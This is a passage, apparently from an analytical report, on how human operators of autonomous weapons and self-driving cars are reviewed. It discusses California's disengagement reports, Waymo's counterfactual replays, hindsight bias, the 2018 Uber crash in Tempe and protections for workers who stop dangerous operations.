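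Congress may make the requirements more specific. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write the existing review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets and to let people intervene or end an attack. The Pentagon would also have to track failures and near misses. If near misses included attacks that operators stopped in time, reviewers would have much better evidence about those operators. The draft relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check the weapons, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

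Other changes may reduce the operator's role. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes April 2026 targeting guidance on future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." Pentagon officials said a human remains involved in every critical decision. But monitoring an attack is harder than starting one, because the monitor must notice an error while the machine is already acting. Studies of complacency suggest that people do this poorly when the machine is usually right.

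Reviewers may also have less time. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo in September calling for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Commanders were to treat delay as a risk, and officials who rejected a request had to sign an explanation. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new version followed in November, so these details may have changed.

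Delay can kill people when drones are attacking a base, but if officials have to justify only their refusals, they have a reason to approve doubtful cases. According to the memo, a weapon is a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely. A short written explanation of how reviewers established that they can would make approvals as accountable as refusals.

In an emergency, the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative text in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, sets out a duty to give notice of such waivers. These notices would show how often the Pentagon skips the review, but not how carefully it conducts the reviews it does hold.

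Outsiders know very little about the Pentagon's reviews of autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons or say whether it had approved any. No public record appears to explain how officials in a senior review judged an operator's ability to stop a weapon. Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy could exploit the details, but the Pentagon could publish how many weapons it had rejected or changed because their operators had too little time or information.

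KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. The office questioned officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But without monitoring, the Pentagon would have no good way to find out whether operators were stopping the errors that reviewers expected them to stop.

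## Reading operators' interventions as evidence about the machine

For more than a decade, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report when the automated driving failed or a test driver had to take over. The number of takeovers depends partly on how cautious the drivers are, what roads they use and how the company counts, but campaigners and journalists treated the totals as a measure of how good the cars were.

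### What California's old reports counted

California's rules for test drivers took effect on September 16, 2014, according to the California Code of Regulations. A companion rule in the Code, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement in a car with a test driver as occurring only when the technology failed or when safe operation required the driver to take over immediately. A company did not have to report a driver switching to manual control to park for lunch.

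California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the last draft of the new rules before adoption, includes the old text as well as the changes. Under the old rules, companies filed one report a year. For each disengagement, they gave the type of road, the cause in plain language, and whether the software or a person had initiated it. They also reported how many miles each car had driven itself, so anyone could calculate the miles per disengagement.

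Collision Repair's *New regulations say driverless cars need a driver capable of taking control* lists some early results. The last column is calculated by simple division.

| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 16,662 | 405 | 41 |
| Volkswagen | 10,416 | 260 | 40 |
| Nissan | 1,485 | 106 | 14 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 1,738 | 1,031 | 1.7 |
| Tesla | Not stated | 0 | Unknown |

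Delphi's cars apparently went 24 times as far between disengagements as Mercedes-Benz's. Better software may explain part of the gap, but the companies may also have tested on very different roads, and each decided for itself when safety had "required" a takeover. A company that interpreted "required" strictly would report fewer disengagements for the same driving.

The written causes were more useful than the totals because an engineer or regulator can follow up a specific defect. Bosch reported that its cars had failed to detect traffic lights, and Google's technology had disengaged 13 times because of the weather. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, valued the reports for showing the public how the technology was performing, and cited the 2017 filings to argue that the cars still needed a human driver. By February 2020, developers were complaining that the data was neither a relevant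 nor an accurate measure of technical progress, according to FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020).

### Why miles per disengagement is a poor score

Suppose two companies each test a car for 10,000 miles. The first car makes two dangerous mistakes. Its cautious drivers catch both and also take over 18 times when there is no danger, so the company reports 500 miles per disengagement. The second car makes six dangerous mistakes. Its drivers catch five, miss one and never take over needlessly, so the company reports 2,000 miles per disengagement. The second company's figure is four times better even though its car made three times as many dangerous mistakes.

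Most recorded stops can be needless even when the operator is excellent. In another invented example, one moment in 10,000 is dangerous, and an operator stops the machine in 95% of dangerous moments and only 1% of safe ones. A million moments include 100 dangerous ones, and the operator stops the machine in 95 of them. The other 999,900 are safe, and the operator stops it in about 9,999 of those.

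share of stops that were justified = 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

The operator is therefore right in only about 1% of stops. Most stops are needless because danger is rare, as with the false alarms in the earlier example, not because the operator has poor judgement. Someone who stopped at random would be right in 0.01% of stops, so this operator's stops are 94 times as likely to coincide with a real danger. In signal detection terms, the operator's d′ is about 4, twice that of the driver at the start of a shift in that example.

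The next table compares this operator with a worse one, and then with the same operator supervising a car that produces a tenth as many dangers.

| Per million moments | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | Needless stops | Share of stops justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good operator | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| Worse operator (catches 50%, stops in 0.5% of safe moments) | 50 | 50 | 5,000 | 0.99% |
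| Good operator, safer car | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

The worse operator misses ten times as many dangers but has a slightly higher share of justified stops, so a company that ranked its operators by that share would put the worse one first.

In the last row, the car improves and the dangers fall by 90%, but the total number of stops falls by less than 1%, from 10,094 to about 10,009. Miles per disengagement would therefore barely change. The share of the operator's stops that were justified would fall tenfold, and a manager might wrongly conclude that the operator had become jumpy.

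A reviewer judging the operator also needs to know how many dangers the operator missed and how many safe moments passed without an intervention. A log of interventions contains neither number. The company could estimate both by having someone examine every crash and near miss, plus a random sample of recordings in which the operator did nothing.

### What California collects now

In April 2025 the California DMV proposed collecting much more information about disengagements. Companies would have had to report monthly and include every occasion when a driver thought it appropriate to switch off the automated driving. For each one, they would have chosen a cause from a long list that included perception errors and poor lighting. They would not have been allowed to leave out an event on the grounds that a simulation predicted no crash.

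The California DMV acknowledges that the industry collectively opposed this. Companies argued that drivers often disengage for routine or discretionary reasons, which do not indicate a system failure, and suggested reporting system failures instead. By December the department had agreed, and its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* credits the companies' comments for the change.

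In its final explanation, the department wrote that the old reports did not provide "meaningful safety insights". It wanted data on how the system performed, unaffected by companies' operating decisions or cautious practices. This is a fair criticism of the totals, but the department also described the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. The rule's text was much narrower, and the description better fits the department's 2025 proposal.

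The new reporting duties began 120 days after the rules took effect. TÜV Rheinland's *USA* gives the effective date as April 28, 2026, so the duties began in late August. Besides crash reports, the January draft requires companies to report four things every month:

- **System failures.** When a car has a test driver, the company reports each occasion on which the driver took over because of a system failure. It gives the time, the location and the cause in plain language.
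- **Immobilizations.** When a driverless car gets stuck, the company reports how long it was stopped and how people tried to move it. It also states whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks.
- **Hard braking.** The company reports when the automated system brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second (11 km/h), on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more. It names the type of object that triggered the braking, or reports that the software recognised none.
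- **Miles.** The company reports the distance its cars drove in autonomous mode.

A system failure is a malfunction, in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from driving reliably. The definition includes degraded driving by the system. Companies must report these failures whatever their simulations predict, a requirement carried over from the department's 2025 proposal. The department can also ask for sensor data and camera footage from the 30 seconds before a failure.

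The new reports are an improvement in several ways. The department hears about problems within weeks instead of up to a year later, and it gets exact locations. Hard braking with no recognised object may show that a car reacts to things that are not there. The old reports would have captured this only if somebody had disengaged the system.

The department loses information about precautionary takeovers. Suppose a test car passes too close to a cyclist because its engineers set the passing distance too small, and the driver steers away. The company could argue that nothing malfunctioned because the software did what its engineers intended, in which case the takeover would appear in none of the four reports. The driver's own braking would not count as hard braking either, because the car was no longer in autonomous mode. The department can request information about any incident on public roads,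 but it has to know what to ask about, so it might never find out even if drivers did this 40 times at the same junction.

A broad reading of "malfunction" would reduce this loss. The inclusion of both degraded driving and, among the listed causes, the actions of other road users supports that reading. Even then, the company would make the initial classification. In the German tests of a Volkswagen van, an expert could separate critical failures from false positives only because the team had recorded all 30 interventions.

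### Replaying the event without the operator

A company can investigate whether a takeover was necessary by running a counterfactual replay, a simulation of what would have happened had the operator not intervened. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, explain how Waymo does this. All of them worked for the company. The method has five steps:

1. Waymo takes the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data.
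2. It feeds these into a simulator that runs the self-driving software, which then drives the simulated car for a few seconds.
3. It checks whether the simulated car would at any point occupy the same space as another road user, using the path that road user actually took. If not, the replay predicts no contact.
4. If the paths do overlap, Waymo replaces the other road user's recorded path with a simulated one. A model of human behaviour determines how soon that person would have reacted, and how hard they would have braked or swerved.
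5. If the two still collide, Waymo estimates how severe the impact would have been from the speeds, the angle and what the car hit.

The fourth step is necessary because other people respond to what the car does. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross. The operator takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the replay, the car keeps slowing and the recorded vehicle behind runs into it. A real driver would probably have braked, so the model adds that response.

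The software version also affects the result of a replay. For this study, Waymo replayed each event with the version that was in the car at the time. Engineers had since used those events to improve the software, so a replay with the newest version would have made the car look better than it was. Replays with new software are still useful for checking whether a fix works.

### Where a replay can go wrong

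The biggest uncertainty is how other people would have behaved. Waymo's model predicts one response for each situation, but drivers differ, and each driver's attention varies. Schwall and colleagues accept that some of the contacts they predicted might not have happened, and that some events they predicted would end without contact might have ended in a collision. They suggest that a future method could assign probabilities to a range of outcomes.

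A replay's result sometimes depends on a single assumption. In one event, a vehicle came towards a Waymo car at night on the wrong side of the road. The analysts assumed that the oncoming driver was badly impaired or exhausted and would not have swerved, so the replay ended with the vehicle hitting the stationary Waymo car at 29 mph. If they had assumed an alert driver, the replay might have shown no contact.

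Another, less obvious weakness is that the method can make the machine look safe when another road user has reacted to the operator's action. Waymo uses the behaviour model only when the third step finds an overlap. Suppose an operator takes over and brakes sharply, and an approaching cyclist sees this and stops. In the replay, the car continues without braking, but the recorded cyclist still stops. The paths do not cross, so the replay clears the event, even though the cyclist might have ridden on if the car had not braked.

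The simulator can also be wrong about how the car would have behaved. The sensor data were recorded from the path the operator drove, so they match what the car would have sensed less closely as the simulated car moves away from that path. Waymo limits this problem by simulating only a few seconds. Its published results also count only contact, so they don't count near misses or a car running a red light on an empty road.

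Finally, Waymo is judging itself. It wrote the software, built the simulator and chose the assumptions, and its behaviour models are proprietary. It deserves some credit for publishing collisions that occurred only in simulation, which few companies would volunteer. But an outside researcher cannot rerun the events from the published descriptions. A regulator could ask for the raw recordings of a random sample of events and have another team replay them, with slower and faster reactions from other road users.

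### What Waymo's replays found

The 2020 study covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with an operator on board, and 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020. Of the 47 contacts it reports, 18 were real and 29 came from replaying events without the operator's takeover. In two of the 29, the car had also made contact on the road after the operator took over, but the replay predicted a somewhat worse collision. In the other 27, the operator had avoided contact.

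None of the 47 contacts would be expected to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. In eight, an airbag went off or probably would have, and five of those came from replay. Nearly all 47 involved a mistake or traffic violation by somebody else.

Without replay, the record would have understated the risk of angled collisions, which typically happen at junctions and tend to be more serious. Of the 18 real contacts, 14 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the Waymo car, and only one was an angled collision. Replay added 14 more angled collisions, which the operators had apparently prevented.

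These figures don't give a reliable success rate for the operators. Operators avoided 27 contacts, and 19 real contacts happened with an operator on board, counting the two that replay made worse, so the rate would be 59%. But an operator in a stationary car can do little about a driver approaching from behind, so it isn't useful to count many of the 19 as missed dangers. The 27 may also be too low or too high, depending on the replays.

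Schwall and colleagues expect Waymo's operators to avoid collisions better than ordinary drivers, because Waymo selects and trains them, monitors them for drowsiness, and leaves them free to concentrate on supervision. The study does not measure whether they do. Selection and training may well help, but the experiments on vigilance are a reason to doubt that supervising a car makes people more attentive than driving it.

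Replay predicted no contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements. At least 27 did lead to a predicted contact, so there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles on average. The paper counts every time the automated driving was switched off, and only a tiny fraction of those had to do with safety, so this total is not comparable with a count under California's old definition. As the base-rate example shows, the very low share of predicted contacts does not show that Waymo's operators were too nervous.

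### Allowing for replay errors

Suppose a company replays 50 interventions and finds that four would have ended in contact. It clears the other 46. If 5% of those cleared events would really have ended in contact, the replay has missed about two:

4 + (0.05 × 46) = 6.3

The better estimate is about six contacts, 50% more than the company reported. This assumes all four predictions of contact were correct. If one was a false alarm, the estimate would be about five.

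The 5% in this example is the share of cleared events that were wrongly cleared. A company might instead report that its replay misses 5% of real contacts, which would have a much smaller effect on the estimate, making it 4 ÷ 0.95, or about 4.2. A reviewer needs to know which error rate the company measured.

Small error rates matter more when there are many interventions. If Waymo's replays had wrongly cleared one in 1,000 of its 27,000 or more disengagements, Waymo would have missed at least another 27 contacts, about as many as it found. The true error rate may be far lower, because most of those disengagements were routine and easy to clear. But independent analysts would have to re-examine about 3,000 randomly chosen cleared events and find no mistakes to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. It would be more efficient to skip the routine disengagements and check those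 where another road user was close.

A company can also test its simulator on ordinary driving in which nobody intervened, by starting a replay at an arbitrary point and comparing the prediction with what the car and other road users did next. This would reveal errors in how the simulator models the car's braking, but it would be less informative about emergencies, in which people behave differently.

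### How Waymo thinks people should use the figures

*Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023) sets out Waymo's view of what such counts can support. By then Waymo had completed a million miles with no operator on board, and it reported 20 contacts and no injuries. All 20 contacts actually happened, so nobody had to predict what would have happened without an operator. Favaro and colleagues expect a company to rely heavily on simulation and supervised testing before it removes the operator, and to replace those predictions with observations as driverless miles accumulate.

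Favaro and colleagues warn against simple comparisons between self-driving cars and human drivers. Self-driving cars detect even trivial contacts, while about 60% of human drivers' crashes that only damage property go unreported to the police. Data on minor events are therefore reliable for the cars but not for human drivers. For serious crashes, the human records are reliable, but the cars have had too few such crashes to calculate a meaningful rate. Favaro and colleagues call this the "credibility paradox". The 2020 study was limited in the same way, because its 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of minor contacts but not to draw conclusions about severe ones.

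They also warn that an overall rate can hide an unacceptable risk in particular situations. The 2020 data may contain an example. In four of the replays, the Waymo car slowed to turn right and another driver tried to pass it on the right. Those four contacts make little difference to a rate based on 6.1 million miles, but they suggest that the way the car makes such turns may confuse other drivers. Waymo sets limits for individual events as well as for overall rates, and looks closely at minor events that could have been serious under slightly different conditions.

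This advice is sound, and it applies to interventions too. But Waymo is advising on how to judge its own product, and the paper gives no threshold that a car must meet before the company removes the operator, so an outsider who agreed with every point still could not tell whether a particular car had passed.

### Choosing which interventions to count

A regulator can count every intervention, only those tied to a system failure, or only those that replay confirms. Suppose the company attributes 12 of the 50 interventions in the earlier record to system failures.

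| What counts | Total | What the total hides | How a company could lower it without improving the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every intervention | 50 | How many were necessary | Discourage takeovers, or test on easier roads |
| Those tied to a failure | 12 | Poor decisions by software that worked as designed | Classify doubtful cases as precautions |
| Those that replay confirms | 4 | Near misses, traffic violations and contacts that the replay wrongly cleared | Choose favourable assumptions for the simulator |

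Counting every intervention leaves the company the least room for interpretation, but it gives managers a reason to tell drivers to wait before intervening, as Tesla's supervisors reportedly did. The other two methods have the considerable advantage of not penalising a company for needless stops, so drivers can be as cautious as they like.

The failure count and the replay count can also include quite different events. In one of Waymo's replays, a lorry failed to stop at a stop sign. The simulated car braked fully and slowed from 44 to 31 mph, but the lorry and the car still collided, and the impact to the car's side would probably have set off an airbag. The software seems to have worked as intended, so under a narrow reading of California's new rule, a company would not have to report a takeover that prevented such a crash. The replay count would leave out a case where a car lost track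 of a parked bus for a second and then found it again, although an engineer would want to know about the lapse.

The best arrangement is probably for companies to record every intervention and report system failures and predicted contacts separately, because no single total is adequate. The regulator would not publish the overall total as a score. It would have someone independent check a random sample of the remaining interventions, which the company considers harmless. This would cost more than California's system, but checking a few hundred events a year would make it much riskier for a company to misclassify interventions.

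The record should include the driver's reason for taking over, written down before anyone runs the replay. A driver who learns that the car would have stopped by itself may start to doubt what they saw. The driver's first account may also mention something the sensors missed, such as a child's face behind a parked van, and a replay built from those sensors would leave it out.

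## Judging a stop, or a failure to stop, after the event

After an accident or an expensive stop, someone has to decide whether the operator acted reasonably. The fair standard is what the operator could have known at the time. The outcome is a poor guide because it depends partly on luck, and even a careless driver can avoid an accident many times.

What an operator "could have known" includes everything an attentive person in that seat would have seen, heard and felt, and what training and earlier trips had taught the operator about the machine. A driver who was reading a message therefore cannot be excused for not seeing the pedestrian. But the standard leaves out facts that only the recordings reveal, such as how the software had labelled an object.

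### How likely the danger has to be

The calculation for deciding whether operator or machine should prevail also works for a single decision. Let *p* be the chance of danger, judged from what the operator could know, *C* the cost of a needless stop, and *H* the harm from a missed danger. As before, stopping is right when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*).

If *H* is a thousand times *C*, the threshold is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. An operator who stops 1,000 times at that probability of danger will find a real danger about once. All 1,000 stops are still reasonable, which is another reason not to judge operators by the share of their stops that prove justified.

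American courts have used similar reasoning about negligence since 1947, when Judge Learned Hand decided a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was ashore. He wrote that an owner is at fault if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would cause. The attendant had been away for 21 hours, and Hand held the barge's owner partly responsible.

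The chance of danger needed to justify a stop is higher when stopping is itself dangerous. Suppose a needless stop normally causes 1 unit of harm through delay, and a missed danger causes 1,000. On a busy motorway, a hard stop also has a 2% chance of causing a rear-end collision, which adds 500 units. The average harm from a needless stop is then 1 + (0.02 × 500) = 11 units, and the threshold rises from about 0.1% to about 1.1%. The threshold also rises if the stop comes too late to prevent all the harm. Without the collision risk, a stop that would prevent only half the harm is worth making when the chance of danger exceeds about 0.2%.

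Nobody does this arithmetic at the wheel, and a reviewer will rarely know *p* precisely, but the calculation is still useful because a rough estimate is often enough. If the threshold is 0.1%, an operator who saw a pedestrian near the kerb and a car that wasn't slowing had ample reason to brake, whether the true chance of a collision was 1% or 30%. The reviewer should also consider what else the operator could have done. Easing off the accelerator has much smaller downsides than an emergency stop, so it was probably justified at a lower level of danger.

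### How knowing the outcome distorts judgement

A reviewer usually learns how the event ended before estimating how dangerous it looked. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. Readers who did not know the result gave a British victory an average chance of about 34%, while readers told that the British had won gave it 57%. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and their estimates still shifted towards it, a tendency called hindsight bias.

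Outcome bias is a related error, in which people rate the same decision as worse because it turned out badly. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 with five studies of medical decisions and gambles. Participants had all the information the decision-maker had, so the outcome gave them no new evidence about the quality of the choice, but they still rated the thinking as better when the result was good. Participants who were asked whether outcomes should count said they should not, but had let outcomes influence their ratings anyway.

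Professionals also judge the same decisions more harshly when the outcome is worse. In a 1991 study by Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 112 anaesthetists judged the care in 21 cases that had gone wrong. Each case had two versions, identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points.

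A 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski is especially relevant because it concerned an operator on standby. Participants considered whether a city should pay someone to staff a drawbridge during the winter in case of a flood. The rule was to take the precaution if the chance of a flood exceeded 10%. Of those who decided beforehand, 24% thought the city should pay. Others learned that the city had not paid and a flood had followed, and 57% of them found it negligent. A third group also received a judge's instructions warning them about hindsight, but this made no significant difference.

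Other remedies for hindsight bias have worked better. In 1988 Hal Arkes and colleagues gave 194 neuropsychologists a case with three possible diagnoses. Those who had to write down a reason why each diagnosis might be correct showed less hindsight bias than those who did not. In a 1998 mock trial run by Stallard and Worthington, the bias also fell when a defence lawyer urged jurors not to second-guess the decision.

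None of these experiments tested professional accident investigators, who may do better because they work from recordings and have months to think. Some research reviews have also found that hindsight bias is small on average. But the effects on the anaesthetists and mock jurors were large enough to change a verdict, so precautions seem worthwhile. The most direct is to withhold the outcome. An investigator could take a recording that ends at the moment of decision, mix it with recordings of uneventful trips, and ask experienced operators whether they would intervene in each. If most would have let the machine continue, it is hard to call the original operator careless for doing so.

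### The Tempe crash

The Uber crash of March 2018 received an unusually thorough review. At 9:58 p.m., a Volvo with Uber's self-driving system was on its second lap of a test route in Tempe, Arizona, when it hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The speed limit was 45 mph. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera pointed at the operator.

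| Seconds before impact | The self-driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and the system labels her a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The label switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | The label changes to bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | The label changes to unknown object, and the system plans to steer around her | Looking down |
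| 1.2 | The system recognises an imminent collision and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The operator's steering switches the system off | Steers left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane.

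Uber had designed its system to wait one second whenever avoiding a collision would require very hard braking, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent stops. The system did not alert the operator when that second began. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision when the second ended, the car would sound a warning and slow gently, but it would not brake hard to make the impact less severe.

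The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, varying Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, also found that the standard car would have stopped in time or slowed considerably.

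### What the operator could have seen

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the drive. She was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no activity.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, and that seems right. It found that Herzberg would have been in such a driver's normal field of view by 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car came out of a curve. It calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time, and that an attentive driver would have taken 2 to 4 seconds in total to notice and respond. That left little time, given that drivers in one collection of takeover studies needed 2.72 seconds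 on average. But the car didn't have to stop completely, because in most of Volvo's simulations, braking that began 1.4 seconds before impact gave Herzberg enough time to walk clear.

Following Uber's instructions would have used up some of that time. The company expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not because the software had mislabelled something. An operator who obeyed would have waited while the car approached Herzberg without slowing. At the thresholds calculated above, waiting would have been a mistake, since braking needlessly on that road would have done very little harm.

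This operator, however, was watching a screen instead of the road, so she made no judgement about Herzberg that a reviewer could assess. About 23 minutes earlier, on the first lap, the operator had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, and nobody was hurt. That decision was at least as bad as the later one, but a reviewer who considered only outcomes would never have examined it.

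### One crash, two kinds of judgement

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, and it traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed as factors Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and weak supervision by Arizona's transportation department.

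Uber played a substantial part. Until autumn 2017 it had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. A second person could have spotted hazards and would have discouraged the operator from watching television. Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, but after the change there was usually no colleague in the car to see a violation.

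Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely checked the footage. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 the company identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash, and she had received an award for her performance in late 2017. The phone violations were direct evidence of inattention, and Uber also had reason to expect it because experiments had already found that people watch less carefully when a machine usually works.

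Arizona required no application to test self-driving cars with an operator on board. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that a state oversight committee met only twice, and that a member told investigators the committee thought many other states' laws stifled innovation without adding much safety.

Only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, as Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. The prosecutor returned the case to the Phoenix area, where officials still had to decide whether to charge the operator, Rafaela Vasquez (Los Angeles Times, 2019). They charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation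 (Newsday, 2023). Under the plea agreement, the conviction would become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation (KTNV).

*Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* (Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli, 2023) separates several kinds of responsibility that help explain the difference. People have duties that come with their role. They can also help cause an accident, be legally liable for it, or deserve moral blame. Someone can contribute to an accident without deserving blame. For example, an engineer might follow good practice and still leave a fault in the software. When many people make decisions in a large organisation, it can be difficult even in principle to say who was responsible for the result.

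A safety board looks for every cause that somebody could remove, while a criminal court decides whether a defendant committed a specific crime. It was reasonable to hold the operator to account because she knowingly broke a rule meant to protect people like Herzberg. But the criminal case does not fully explain the crash, because it does not cover the decisions that left the operator alone and unchecked. The prosecutor also cleared Uber eight months before the NTSB published its findings on the company's safety culture.

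### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB made six recommendations in November 2019. Two went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The table combines NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* with NHTSA's list of the recommendations it still has open.

| Recipient | Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require companies to submit a safety self-assessment before road tests (H-19-47) | Open |
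| NHTSA | Evaluate those assessments, including how companies monitor operators (H-19-48) | Open |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing operator inattention (H-19-49) | No closure listed |
| Arizona | Have experts evaluate each application before issuing a permit (H-19-50) | No closure listed |
| The association of state motor vehicle departments | Tell all states about the crash and encourage the same two steps (H-19-51) | Closed December 2020 |
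| Uber's self-driving division | Complete a safety management system (H-19-52) | Closed April 2024 |

A recommendation can be closed without being completed. Uber announced the sale of its self-driving division to the start-up Aurora in 2020, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). The division had made the most relevant changes before the sale. It resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car, a limit of 25 mph, Volvo's emergency braking switched on, and a camera system that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. The two federal recommendations would have applied similar scrutiny to every company.

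### Protecting people who stop

An operator who expects punishment for a needless stop will wait for more certainty than the threshold requires. Some industries therefore give workers stop-work authority, a formal right to halt a job they believe is dangerous. US rules for offshore oil and gas require companies to let anyone on a facility stop work, without fear of reprisal, when there is an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental damage. Everyone else must comply immediately, and work resumes only when the person with overall authority decides that the danger is over.

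Laws against retaliation support this right. US workplace safety rules protect an employee who refuses a task out of a reasonable fear of death or serious injury, if there is no time to call an inspector and no reasonable alternative. The Supreme Court upheld that protection in 1980, in the case of two men who refused to walk on a wire screen after a colleague had fallen through it to his death. But the rule mainly concerns danger to the worker, so it is less suited to test drivers, who often brake to protect somebody else.

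Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 comes closer to what such drivers need. It protects workers who take appropriate steps to shield themselves or others from what they reasonably believe is serious and imminent danger. A tribunal must judge those steps by the circumstances, including what the worker knew and the advice available at the time. This is the standard set out at the start of this section. The Act does not protect workers whose steps were so negligent that a reasonable employer might have punished them. It did not cover Tesla's test drivers, who worked under American law and reportedly feared for their jobs if they took over too soon.

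Confidential reporting helps reviewers learn about mistakes that caused no accident. Since 1976, pilots and controllers in the United States have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA runs the system because people are more willing to admit mistakes to an agency that cannot suspend their licence. For similar reasons, US law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

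Aviation safety specialists use the term "just culture" for a workplace that does not punish honest errors but does punish serious misconduct. European Union law on aviation reporting excludes gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts from this protection. One common test is whether another person with the same training might well have done the same thing in that situation. A driver who misjudged a cyclist's speed would usually be protected, but the Tempe operator would not, because she chose to watch a programme at the wheel. However, the 18 violations that Uber had already found suggest that other operators might have done the same, and that punishing individuals had not solved the problem.

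### Whether people use their authority to stop

People who have the right to stop do not always use it. The best figures come from aviation. Airlines generally tell pilots to abandon a landing and climb away if the approach is unstable, for instance because the aircraft is too fast, and many promise not to punish them for it. In 2017 the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit group, reported that pilots abandoned only about 3% of unstable approaches. Pilots may continue mainly because most unstable approaches end in a safe landing and many pilots consider the criteria too strict, rather than because they fear punishment. Each safe landing after an unstable approach also makes the rule easier to ignore next time.

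There is less evidence from other industries, but it supports the same conclusion. In August 2012, workers at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a leaking pipe. They had the authority to stop work, but the unit kept running for more than two hours while crews investigated. The pipe then ruptured, and a vapour cloud engulfed 19 employees. Eighteen escaped just before the cloud ignited. The other, a firefighter, was inside a fire engine when the fireball engulfed it, and escaped afterwards. In a survey of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig's crew weeks before the rig exploded in 2010, 46% said some workers feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

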